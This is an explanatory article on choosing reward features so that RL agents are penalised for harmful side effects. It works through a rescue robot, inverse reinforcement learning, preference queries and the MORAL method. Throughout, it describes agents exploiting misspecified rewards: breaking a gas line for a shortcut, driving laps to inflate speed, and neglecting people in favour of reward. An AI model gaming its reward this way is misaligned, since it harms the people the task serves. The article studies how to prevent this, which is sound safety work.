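# Choosing reward features so that harmful side effects are penalised

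## What reward features are, and why a missing one lets harm through

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a piece of control software, learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number computed by a rule called the reward function. Designers usually build this rule from a few measured quantities, called reward features (such as steps taken, people rescued or fuel burnt), instead of writing it separately for every situation. They give each feature a weight, which sets how much one unit of it adds to or subtracts from the reward. A designer or a learning algorithm can adjust the weights later, but a poor choice of features is harder to correct. If an agent can cause some harm without changing any of the chosen features, no setting of the weights will penalise that harm.

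### The linear reward

A state describes the situation at one moment, for instance which cell of a floor plan a robot occupies. An action takes the agent from one state to the next, sometimes with an element of chance. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Write φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s, and **w** for the list of weights. A linear reward multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

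R(s) = **w**·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s)

Features may depend on the action as well as the state. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) adds up the rewards along a trajectory ξ to get R(ξ) = **w**·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) holds the total of each feature over the trajectory. Two trajectories with the same feature totals therefore earn the same reward, however else they differ.

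*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) defends writing the reward as a weighted sum of features, with an argument that goes back to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. Linear rewards keep the computation feasible, and they usually suffice even though people's values are surely not linear, because any curvature can go inside the features (a designer can list the square of speed as well as speed). They are also easy to read, since the ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between their features. Doubling every weight changes no decision, so only the ratios matter, and n weights leave n − 1 numbers to find.

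### Two routes to a trapped person

Suppose a robot enters a damaged building to reach a trapped person. Route A takes 4 steps and breaks a gas line. Route B takes 7 steps and breaks nothing. The designer assigns +10 to a rescue and −1 to each step. The robot can also stay where it is, for a reward of 0. If the designer thinks to include a broken gas line, it carries the weight −w, where w is a single number still to be chosen.

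| Option | People rescued | Steps | Gas lines broken | Reward without the gas-line feature | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 6 − w |
| Route B | 1 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the gas-line feature, the robot takes route A, which scores 6 to route B's 3. Changing the other two weights does not help. Raising the rescue reward to +1,000 adds the same amount to both routes, so the gap stays at 3. Cutting the step penalty to 0.01 narrows the gap to 0.03, but route A still scores higher. Route B scores higher only if steps earn a positive reward, which would also reward the robot for taking unnecessary steps on every rescue.

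With the feature included, the robot prefers route B when 6 − w is less than 3, so w must be greater than 3. But w also has an upper limit. If debris blocks route B, the robot has to choose between route A, which scores 6 − w, and doing nothing, which scores 0, so it carries out the rescue only if w < 6. If a designer set w at 50 to be safe, the robot would then leave a person in the rubble to avoid damaging a pipe. The designer therefore has to include the feature and also set its weight between 3 and 6.

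### Side effects

The broken gas line is a side effect, which is a harmful change that the agent causes and that isn't part of its task. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated the problem with a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. They argued that a reward covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to everything else, so the agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task. In the damaged building, that advantage is three steps. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can penalise breaking it, but the robot could also damage many other things, such as electrical sockets and walls, and it may not be feasible to list them all.

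Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give a more everyday example, a self-driving car that speeds through puddles and soaks pedestrians. This is optimal if only travel time counts. They distinguish avoidable side effects from unavoidable ones. When every road to the destination has puddles, somebody has to decide how much splashing to accept for the trip. Similarly, the side effect of route A becomes unavoidable once debris blocks route B. Saisubramanian et al. add that this trade-off is awkward when the task and the damage are measured in different units. In a linear reward, the weight converts between those units, so w > 3 means that a gas line is worth more than three steps.

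Damage that a task requires is not a side effect. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare an agent that breaks a vase while crossing a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both acts are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible acts would rule out the omelette too. They prefer a penalty that outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large gain from using the eggs, which is the same reasoning that puts w between 3 and 6.

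Krakovna and her colleagues penalise the agent for any departure from a baseline state of the world, instead of building the penalty from a list of features. They argue that such lists take a lot of human input and are unlikely to scale to complex and varied environments. This is a serious objection, but I think it also applies in part to their general penalty, since a designer must still choose the baseline and the measure of departure. When they used the starting state as the baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent moved a dish off the conveyor belt because a diner would otherwise have eaten it and changed the world irreversibly.

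In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world in which people value several attributes, each better when higher, and an agent's reward includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. They prove that if the agent's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included attribute, and earn a higher reward, so the optimisation would not yet have converged.

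The paper's example is a system that recommends content, where people value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. All four start at 5, for a total value of 20. An agent rewarded only for revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers the others to 0, so the total falls to about 14. A second theorem shows that the loss is unbounded when, roughly, no attribute can rise or fall without limit while people's welfare stays the same, and the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

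This result depends on the competition for resources. If route A were longer, the robot would leave the gas line alone with or without the feature. Omitting a feature leads to harm when the harmful option scores better on the features that remain, so a designer with limited time should first check what the robot could damage by taking shortcuts.

### Wrong weights and bad measurements

A missing feature is easy to confuse with a wrong weight or a bad measurement. If the weight is too low, say w = 1, the robot scores 5 on route A and 3 on route B, so it takes route A and breaks the gas line even though the reward function includes a gas-line feature. Better data can correct the weight, or the designer can reconsider it. For a bad measurement, suppose the feature counts alarms from a sensor in the main corridor, but route A runs through the cellar. The sensor registers 0, so the robot makes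 the same choice however large w is. Someone reading the reward function would still think the designer had dealt with gas lines.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts the faults in proxy rewards in much the same way. A proxy reward is the one designers write down, while the true reward captures what people want. "Misweighting" means giving a concern the wrong weight. An "ontological" fault means measuring the same concern differently, such as by average vehicle speed instead of commuting time. A "scope" fault means measuring too small an area. For example, a city that monitors traffic only on its highways may push congestion into side streets. The paper has no separate class for missing features, and it classifies a pandemic reward that leaves out political cost as ontological.

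Pan and his colleagues trained agents of increasing size on nine faulty rewards. In five cases, the true reward fell as the agents got larger. These five included only one of the four rewards with wrong weights, but four of the five with other faults. Nine hand-built cases is a small sample, and another of the wrongly weighted rewards, in an Atari game, also lowered the true reward when training ran longer. Still, the pattern fits the gas-line example. A weight that is somewhat off may stay on the right side of the threshold, whereas a missing feature has an effective weight of zero.

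The two faults need different repairs, so it makes sense to test repair methods on both. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a pandemic reward whose penalty for critical cases is 20 times too low, and a traffic reward that lacks the term for vehicle speed. The traffic case also shows that a feature list can omit a benefit as easily as a harm.

### Learning the weights from a person

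A designer who doesn't know what reward value to assign to a gas line can infer one from other people's behaviour. This is called reward learning, and its oldest input is demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from an expert's actions, a reward under which those actions make sense. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an expert driver crossing a city. A learner that infers the driver's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route anywhere, while one that copies the driver's turns won't know what to do at the first new junction. Speed limits and stop signs are features in this example.

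Formally, let μ stand for the feature totals that a policy produces on average. If the expert's policy is the best one, the true weights must satisfy

**w**·μ(expert) ≥ **w**·μ(any other policy).

The learner alternates between adjusting the weights and computing the best policy under them. Setting every weight to zero satisfies the inequality, but so do many nonzero weightings. Each method therefore adds a criterion for choosing among them, such as maximising the margin by which the expert's policy outscores the others.

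People also make mistakes, so many learners model the probability of a trajectory as proportional to exp(βR), where R is the trajectory's reward and β measures the person's reliability. When β is 0 the person's choices are random, and as β grows they approach optimal.

A preference query asks less of the person than a demonstration does. The robot presents two trajectories and the person picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two rewards into a probability:

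P(person prefers B to A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If w = 5, route A scores 1 and route B scores 3, and the formula gives B an 88% chance. If w = 3, the odds are even. The learner shifts its estimate towards weights that make the observed answers likely under this formula.

Suppose a person demonstrates route B. The unknown weights are r for a rescue, s for a step and g for a broken gas line. Route B has a higher reward than route A when r + 7s > r + 4s + g, which simplifies to 3s > g. With s = −1, this gives g < −3, so the learner infers that w > 3. If the person later takes route A because debris blocks B, the learner also infers that w < 6.

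Shi and Knox treat every answer this way, as a flat cut through the space of possible weights that discards everything on one side. Their method constructs the next pair of trajectories so that the cut halves what remains. If w is known to lie between 3 and 6, a useful question is whether the person prefers route A or a clean route of 8 steps, because the answer shows whether w is above or below 4. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of features and κ rises with the precision the designer asks for, so it grows linearly with the number of features but only slowly with precision.

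Without the gas-line feature, the same demonstration gives 3s > 0, so route B is better than route A only if the person likes extra steps. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) describes a similar error in a robot arm. A person moves a cup in an arc around a laptop, and from this one demonstration the robot might conclude that the person likes curved trajectories. Such errors cause harm later, because a robot with a positive weight on steps will take unnecessary steps in the next building while someone waits for it.

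*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies learners that lack some of the teacher's features. It defines the teaching risk as the length of the part of the true weight vector that the learner's features cannot represent, after the whole vector is scaled to length 1. With true weights of 10, −1 and −5 and no gas-line feature, the risk is 5/√126, or about 0.45. The paper proves that, under a smoothness condition, if the risk is above zero, the truly best policy looks suboptimal under every weighting of the learner's own features. The damaged building roughly fits this result, although it has too few routes to meet the smoothness condition. A beats B if the learner penalises steps, some 20-step route beats B if it rewards them, and all the routes tie if it gives them no weight.

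More demonstrations may expose the problem. Suppose the person next takes the shorter of two routes in a building without gas lines, which requires s < 0. No weight on steps fits both choices, so a learner can reconcile them only by treating one as an error. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use this by having the robot estimate β along with the weights. They simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping a cup away from a person's body, for a robot whose features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. The robot's estimate spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β, indicating that none of these features explained the motion. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) reports that a check of this kind significantly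 reduced unintended learning in tests where people physically corrected a robot.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that the check can fail when the listed features explain the input fairly well. For example, a positive weight on steps perfectly explains a single demonstration of route B, unless the designer has ruled out such weights beforehand. Preference queries can also miss the problem. If a question describes the routes only by their listed features, such as "4 steps or 7?", the person will say 4 without learning about the gas line.

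An underspecified feature is a milder problem than a missing one. It is on the list, but the human input so far does not determine its weight, perhaps because no demonstration went near a gas line. A well-chosen question is enough to settle the weight.

### Three weights or 180

Despite this trouble, people restrict a learner to a list of features because it then has fewer numbers to learn. Suppose the building is a grid of 36 cells and the robot has 5 actions (four moves and staying put). Without features, a reward function is a table with a separate entry for each action in each cell, or 180 numbers in all. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the general case, where the space of rewards has one dimension for every pair of state and action, and a set of K features reduces the learner's task to finding K weights. In this example K is 3, so the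 learner has to find 3 weights instead of 180 numbers.

A demonstration of route B passes through 7 of the 180 table entries and gives little information about the other 173. With features, the same 7 steps narrow down a weight that applies wherever a gas line runs. If the next building has 100 cells, a table needs 500 new entries, while the feature-based reward keeps the same 3 weights. Bobu and colleagues write in the 2022 paper that a finite feature set shrinks the space of possible reward functions, so less data is needed to search it.

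But the list also limits what anyone can teach the robot. A table can include a penalty for the one cell where the gas line runs, even if nobody involved has ever thought about gas lines, whereas three weights can do so only if somebody put gas lines on the list. Neural networks that learn a reward from raw sensor readings are as flexible as a table, but many different rewards then fit the same demonstrations, and telling them apart takes a large and varied set of demonstrations. The 2022 paper points out that the limit holds whether the function combining the listed features is linear or a neural network, because the information those features leave out is gone before the function receives its input.

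Arora and Doshi write in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that hand-designed features give structure to the reward, but that they add to the engineer's work and a complete set is often unrealistic to specify. A robot could always drive onto terrain that its designer forgot to include.

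## From a task's objectives to a short list of features

The robot in the damaged building needed only three weights because somebody had already decided to measure rescues, steps and gas lines. Shi and Knox set out a procedure for making that decision. The designer asks people what the task is for, picks a set of measurements that accounts for their answers and requires few resources, and then asks for preferences between pairs of trajectories to set the weights. The paper proves that the selection step finds the set requiring the fewest resources, and it takes the number of questions from earlier work on optimisation. It reports no experiment with people or a trained agent, so nobody yet knows how well the whole procedure works in practice.

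### Asking why each objective matters

In their example of a car journey, a passenger might want the car to avoid traffic, roadworks and tolls, to take fuel-efficient routes, and to drive safely and smoothly. The designer asks why each of these matters, then why each answer matters, until there is no more basic reason to give. This reduces the six stated objectives to four fundamental ones. Traffic and roadworks matter because they take time, and tolls and fuel because they cost money. Safe and smooth driving matters because it means fewer collisions and less discomfort.

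The approach comes from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, he calls an objective fundamental if it matters in itself, and a means objective if it matters only for what it helps achieve. He warns against judging options on both kinds, because that counts the same thing twice. For example, a car that loses one point per minute and ten more per traffic jam would take a detour that adds 15 minutes to avoid a jam that adds 10.

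A designer often can't measure a fundamental objective directly, so Shi and Knox look for outcome variables that can stand in for it. For the car, these are trip duration in seconds, trip cost in dollars, peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for collisions, and a satisfaction score for discomfort. If no measure exists, they suggest breaking the objective into more concrete parts. If a measure isn't available during training, the designer can use one of its causes instead. If an agent could game a measure, they recommend using several at once, chosen so that gaming all of them would require behaviour close to what people wanted.

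Peak acceleration may be a poor feature for penalising collisions with pedestrians. A 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 14 metres per second loses only about 0.7 metres per second. If the impact lasts a tenth of a second, the deceleration is about 7 metres per second squared, compared with roughly 8 in an emergency stop on a dry road. A car that brakes hard and misses the pedestrian could therefore score worse than one that hits the pedestrian without braking.

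The questioning also has to start from objectives that somebody has listed, and people leave a lot out. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list what mattered to them in choosing an MBA programme, and then to tick the relevant items on a master list of 28. The 62 students who completed the task ticked 13.6 items on average, and 7.6 of those were missing from their own lists. 71% of the students had missed at least one of their five most important objectives. These students had recently made the decision for themselves, so a designer who has to imagine harms to strangers in a building they have never seen probably does worse.

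In *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney got people to write longer lists of objectives, of the same quality, by showing them category names, or by challenging them to do better and warning them that important objectives were missing. Keeney advises each person to write a list alone before any group discussion, and to take one possible plan and ask what would be bad about it. Asking what would be bad about a plan looks the most useful for side effects. Someone who pictures the robot on route A may well think of the gas line, which they would miss by asking why steps matter, because that question leads only to time. Language models can also hold this conversation and write the features, as in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026).

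### Choosing the cheapest cover

The questioning usually produces more outcome variables than the designer wants to measure, and some largely repeat others. Shi and Knox draw the variables as a graph, with an arrow from one variable to another if the first has a causal effect on the second. The arrows may not form a loop, so when two variables affect each other, the designer keeps only the arrow that starts from the one that can be measured first. For example, Shi and Knox say that trip time and collisions affect each other, and the designer keeps the arrow from trip time to collisions. Each variable has a cost, which can reflect the price of a sensor or the quality of its data. The designer also marks the variables that the reward has to account for.

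The designer looks for the cheapest set of variables that covers all the marked ones. A set S covers a variable v if S contains v, or if v has causes in the graph and S covers every one of them. The definition is recursive, so the designer applies it from the top of the graph down. A variable with no causes is covered only if it is in S. The idea is that anyone who knows all the causes of a quantity doesn't need to measure the quantity too.

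Shi and Knox don't work through an example of selection with measurement costs, so here is one for a rescue robot with four candidate variables. Speed costs 1 to measure and distance to the nearest person costs 2. Collision force costs 5 and depends on both speed and distance. Rescue time costs 2 and depends on speed. The reward has to account for collision force and rescue time.

| Variables kept | Cost | Covers collision force? | Covers rescue time? |
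|---|---|---|---|
| Collision force, rescue time | 7 | Yes, directly | Yes, directly |
| Speed, collision force | 6 | Yes, directly | Yes, through speed |
| Speed, distance | 3 | Yes, through both | Yes, through speed |
| Speed, rescue time | 3 | No, distance is missing | Yes, directly |

Speed and distance form the cover with the lowest total, 3 instead of 7. A designer can check every combination by hand when there are four variables, but 30 variables have more than a billion combinations. Shi and Knox avoid this search by proving that a set is a cover exactly when it contains at least one variable on every path of arrows from a variable without causes to a marked one. If a path had no variable in the set, the set would not cover the path's first variable, and therefore would not cover the next, and so on to the marked one.

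The minimum-cost cover is therefore the minimum-cost set of variables that blocks every path, and computer scientists have known how to find such a set since the 1950s. The problem is like water flowing along the arrows, where each variable lets through at most as many units as its cost. (Formally, the paper splits each variable into an entrance and an exit joined by a pipe of that capacity, and gives the arrows unlimited capacity.) The max-flow min-cut theorem states that the largest possible flow equals the minimum cost of blocking every path. In the example, speed lets through 1 unit and distance 2, while collision force and rescue time have a combined capacity of 7. The maximum flow is 3, and the bottlenecks are speed and distance, so those are the variables to keep.

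If the costs or some of the arrows are unclear, Shi and Knox suggest starting from the marked variables and swapping expensive ones for cheaper causes until the total cost fits a budget. This is only a rule of thumb, because two variables may share a cause and the designer may then count its cost twice.

Either way, the result depends on the graph being complete. If collision force also depends on the load the robot carries, but the graph has no arrow showing this, the algorithm will still accept speed and distance as a cover. The reward would then be the same whether the robot is empty or carrying 80 kg.

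### Fitting the weights

To fit the weights, Shi and Knox use preference queries that each halve the space of possible weights. They start with every weight between 0 and 1, and each query cuts the remaining space through a central point. A query might compare a trip that takes ten minutes longer with one that costs four dollars more. Because the trajectories are hypothetical, the method doesn't need a suitable pair from recorded runs, and the numbers can be rounded to make the question easier.

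The figure of n log κ questions for n features follows from this halving. Here κ = nR/ε, where R is the size of the box and ε is the error the designer will accept. Shrinking the region by a factor of κ in each of n directions reduces its volume by a factor of κⁿ, which takes n log₂ κ halvings. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, three features need about 25 questions and thirty features need about 350, leaving aside a constant factor. A person could answer 25 questions in one sitting, but probably not 350.

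According to *An Improved Cutting Plane Method for Convex Optimization* (Jiang, Lee and colleagues, 2020), no method can improve on n log κ by more than a constant factor. When n is small, Shi and Knox recommend a method that picks the central point by its distance from the cuts made so far. The paper gives a worse figure for this method, n log² κ, which could mean about 200 questions for three features. Picking the point by volume instead achieves n log κ.

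Wrong answers are another reason to keep n small. The method treats every answer as final, so a wrong one can permanently discard the true weights. If a person answers wrongly 5% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 25 questions is 72%. Late errors do little damage because the remaining region is small by then, but an early error can remove half of the box, including the true weights.

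### A cover that cannot penalise the harm

Shi and Knox don't check whether a linear reward built on the cheapest cover can express what people want. For the rescue robot it can't, as a test that isn't in their paper shows. Suppose people want the robot to drive fast along an empty corridor, where the nearest person is 10 metres away, and slowly along a crowded one, where the nearest person is 1 metre away. Let slow be an average speed of 1 metre per second and fast be 3, and let a be the weight on speed and b the weight on distance.

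| Corridor | Speed | Distance | Reward from speed and distance | Speed × closeness | Speed − 2 × (speed × closeness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 10 | a + 10b | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Empty | 3 | 10 | 3a + 10b | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Crowded | 1 | 1 | a + b | 1 | −1 |
| Crowded | 3 | 1 | 3a + b | 3 | −3 |

In the empty corridor, fast scores higher than slow only if 3a + 10b is greater than a + 10b, so a must be positive. In the crowded corridor, slow scores higher than fast only if a is negative. The distance term cancels in both comparisons, so changing b can't resolve the conflict. A positive b would steer the robot towards the empty corridor when it has a choice, but a rescue robot eventually has to approach somebody, and it would do so at full speed.

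A cover can keep all the information about a harm and still leave the reward unable to penalise it. For example, speed and distance together determine how hard the robot could hit someone. The danger of speed depends on the distance, but a linear reward adds a separate term for each, so it can't represent that dependence.

The preference questions wouldn't expose the problem either. Each question gives only the differences between two trajectories, so "2 metres per second faster, at the same distance" is the same question in both corridors, although the right answers are opposite. Shi and Knox count the absence of repeated questions and conflicting answers as an advantage of their method. Here a conflict would have been useful, because a check like the one by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues could have detected the missing feature from it. By default, Shi and Knox's method also allows only weights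 of zero or more, so the designer has to decide in advance that more speed is better.

The simplest repair is to add a feature that multiplies speed by closeness, where closeness is 1 divided by the distance. The weights in the last column of the table, 1 for speed and −2 for the product, rank both pairs correctly. The reward is then speed × (1 − 2/distance), so driving faster raises the reward when the nearest person is more than 2 metres away and lowers it when they are closer. The size of the weight on the product is the distance in metres at which this effect reverses, and any value between 1 and 10 gives the right order in both corridors. The feature needs no new sensor, because the robot already measures speed and distance.

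Collision force would also work, since it already combines speed and distance, but a reward with speed and collision force costs 6. If the sensor registers only real impacts, the robot also learns nothing from this feature until it has hit somebody, so this fix suits training in simulation.

Shi and Knox's defence of linear rewards allows such products, because it puts any nonlinearity inside the features. But their selection step compares only costs and causal paths, so a designer who follows it won't learn that a product is needed. An extra step would be useful, in which the designer checks whether the harm from one feature depends on the value of another. The designer can also get the answer from other people. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) describes a method for learning how a feature's importance changes with the context, in which a person sees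 two states and chooses the one where that feature is better respected. For the rescue robot, the feature would be speed, and the states would differ in how close people are.

Speed is also a poor substitute for rescue time. A robot that drives laps of an empty corridor before going to the trapped person keeps its average speed high while the person waits. Shi and Knox argue that their framework reduces reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways the designer didn't intend, because it builds the reward on people's objectives instead of on intermediate behaviour. But in this example the lowest-cost cover replaces the objective of a quick rescue with the intermediate behaviour of driving fast. Measuring rescue time as well as speed and distance has a total cost of 5, still less than 7.

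### Picking features from demonstrations

A designer could instead skip the interviews and let an algorithm choose the features from recorded behaviour. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) starts with a pool of candidates made up of a robot's state variables, such as joint angles and velocities, and the products of two or three of them. A robot with 17 state variables has 1,139 candidates. If speed and distance were among the variables, the pool would include their product, which the causal cover left out.

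The method assumes, as many reward-learning methods do, that an expert is more likely to produce trajectories that earn more reward. Baimukashev and colleagues estimate the likelihood of each recorded trajectory from how often the expert visits its states and moves from one to the next. They then use the F-statistic, a standard measure, to score each candidate feature by how closely its total over a trajectory tracks the logarithm of that likelihood. They keep the highest-scoring features and learn their weights by inverse reinforcement learning.

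In tests on four simulated robots that learn to move forward, the method kept between 10 and 20 features, while the neural-network rewards used for comparison had 609 parameters. On a two-legged walker, an agent trained with the selected features earned 3,108 on the true reward. An agent with hand-picked features earned 1,233, and the expert earned 4,242. A reward this short is also easy to read and adjust. For one robot, half of the reward's 12 terms involved forward velocity, and doubling the weight on velocity made the robot run faster.

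Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already found that a short list of features can work better than a long one. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the selected features led to a score of 455 out of 500, compared with 115 for the full pool of candidates. They suggest that noise and chance correlations made the full pool harder to learn from. In their other two tasks, however, the full pool did about as well as the selection. The experts in both papers were trained agents, so the results don't show how well the method works with human demonstrations.

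The papers also don't test whether the method keeps a feature for a harm that experts avoid. The more careful the experts are, the more likely the method is to drop such a feature, even though it matters for safety. Suppose a designer records 150 rescues, none of which breaks a gas line. The gas-line feature is 0 every time, so it can't correlate with the log-likelihood and gets no score. If one rescue does break a gas line, and its log-likelihood is two standard deviations below the average, the feature's F-statistic is about 4, compared with about 49 for an ordinary feature with a correlation of 0.5.

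The method can still keep a feature for a rare harm, but only if somebody supplies runs in which the harm happens and the robot's sensors record it. To reduce overfitting, Baimukashev and colleagues add some trajectories from a barely trained agent and label them as unlikely. For example, a designer might add 30 clumsy runs to 150 clean rescues and label each clumsy run two standard deviations below the expert average. If 20 of the clumsy runs break a gas line, the F-statistic rises to about 59 and the feature probably stays.

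Once the feature is on the list, the learner can learn a weight for it even from demonstrations in which no gas lines break. The learner compares its own feature totals with the expert's. If its runs break gas lines and the expert's don't, it lowers the weight on broken gas lines until the totals match. The resulting penalty may still be too small for other buildings. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that matching an expert's feature totals is enough to imitate the expert but doesn't identify the weights. In the damaged building, a penalty of 3.1 steps is enough to make the robot choose route B, but it would be too low in a building where breaking a gas line saves five steps.

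Driving researchers have met a similar difficulty with collisions, which human drivers rarely demonstrate. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learns its other weights from data but fixes the collision weight at −10 by hand, because this modelled drivers more accurately than learning it. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) uses inverse reinforcement learning to train 3,279 driving agents, each on one human lane change. None of the human drivers collided, but 26.7% of the agents did. An agent trained on safe demonstrations can therefore still be unsafe, though the collision rate alone doesn't show whether the cause was a missing feature or a wrong weight.

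Another approach is to infer experts' unstated constraints from what they avoid. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for doing this. One of them, from *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), starts with a description of the task and looks for the constraints that would make the demonstrations most likely. If the task is to reach the trapped person in as few steps as possible, taking 7 steps instead of 4 is odd unless something on route A is off limits. But the detour alone doesn't show whether the expert was avoiding the gas line or, say, an unstable ceiling. A constraint also rules out route A even when debris blocks route B, just as too large a weight would.

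## Rescuing people from a burning room with one added reward term

An algorithm that selects features from demonstrations can only choose from candidates that somebody has already listed. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) at Delft University of Technology tried to get around this limit with a method they called Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning. A neural network learns the missing part of the reward from demonstrations, and a judge's answers to preference queries then determine how much weight that part gets. In the simpler of their two test worlds, the reward has only two terms, one written by hand and one learned.

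That world, called Emergency, is a burning room on a 6 by 6 grid. Six people are lost in it, and one cell holds a fire extinguisher. The agent has 75 steps, and the written reward pays 0.1 for each step it spends at the extinguisher. The reward does not depend on the people. An agent that spent all 75 steps at the extinguisher would collect 7.5 points, so taking 20 steps to rescue everyone would reduce its reward by 2 points. The best policy under the written reward is therefore to walk to the extinguisher and stay there. Raising or lowering the 0.1 would not change this, because it is the only number in the reward. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent neglects what the reward omits because attending to it would use up a scarce resource, in this case steps, that could otherwise earn reward.

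### Learning the second term from demonstrations

A designer who thought of the lost people could simply count rescues. Peschl and colleagues assumed instead that the designer has only examples of good behaviour, and they generated 50 demonstrations by computer. To turn these into a reward they used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier and an agent against each other. The classifier receives a state and an action and estimates the probability D that the pair came from the demonstrations and not from the agent. The agent earns more when its behaviour passes for the demonstrator's. The classifier has a fixed form:

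D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent currently takes action a in state s, and f is the neural network's output, which later becomes the second term of the reward. During this stage the agent's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

Suppose that, when close to a lost person, the demonstrator moves towards them 80% of the time and the agent only 20% of the time. If f is log 0.8, or about −0.22, then D is 0.8 and the agent receives a reward of log 4, or about 1.4, for moving towards the person, so it does so more often. When the agent also reaches 80%, D falls to one half, the reward falls to 0 and the classifier does no better than chance. For an action that the demonstrator takes 1% of the time, f settles near log 0.01, or −4.6. In this idealised case, the learned term scores each action by how typical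 it is of the demonstrator.

This works without anyone defining a rescue, but the result is hard to inspect. In the damaged building, a designer could see that a gas line was worth more than three steps. The network in Emergency contains no such explicit trade-off for a person, and it may also reward habits of the demonstrator that are unrelated to rescue.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) also warn that rewards learned from demonstrations may separate the best behaviour from the rest without ranking the rest correctly. This matters for an agent with two reward terms, because it will usually compromise between them and so do things that no demonstrator did.

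### Setting the weights with preference queries

The learned term has no natural scale. If the network happened to give a good rescue run a total of 300, it would swamp the 7.5 points available at the extinguisher, and equal weights would be far from equal in effect. Peschl and colleagues therefore divide f by the size of the total J that an agent trained on f alone expects to earn:

f̄(s, a) = f(s, a) / |J|

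They take the absolute value because a learned reward can be negative everywhere, as the logarithms above are, and dividing by a negative total would make good behaviour score as bad. They then keep the network fixed and define the full reward as w₁ × (extinguisher reward) + w₂ × f̄, where neither weight is negative.

The remaining task is to find w₁ and w₂. MORAL starts with a prior p(**w**) that spreads belief over the allowed weights, and updates it after every preference query with the Bradley–Terry formula:

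p(**w** | answers) ∝ p(**w**) × P(answer 1 | **w**) × P(answer 2 | **w**) × …

Suppose three candidate weightings are equally likely at first, and both terms are scaled so that an excellent run scores 1. In run A, the agent saves everyone but spends little time at the extinguisher, so it scores 1 on people and 0.2 on fire. In run B, it scores 0.4 on people and 0.9 on fire. The judge prefers run A.

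| Weight on people, on fire | Reward for A | Reward for B | Chance of choosing A | Belief after one such answer | Belief after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 58% | 40% | 85% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 49% | 33% | 14% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 39% | 27% | 2% |

One answer raises the probability of the weighting that favours people only from 33% to 40%. Shi and Knox's halving method learns faster but can't undo a wrong answer, whereas under MORAL's update later answers can outweigh a mistake.

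The agent trains throughout this stage on the average of the weights under current beliefs, so it never has to learn a separate policy for each weighting. The queries compare pairs of its own recent runs. Out of the available pairs, MORAL chooses the one that maximises

min { E[1 − P(A preferred | **w**)], E[1 − P(B preferred | **w**)] }

where E is the average over current beliefs. The first quantity measures how much belief the answer "A" would remove, and the second does the same for "B". Taking the smaller of the two ensures that the query is useful whichever answer comes back. The two quantities always add up to 1, so the smaller is largest when both equal one half. The rule therefore favours queries whose answer is close to a coin toss under current beliefs. The pair in the table scores 0.49, almost the maximum.

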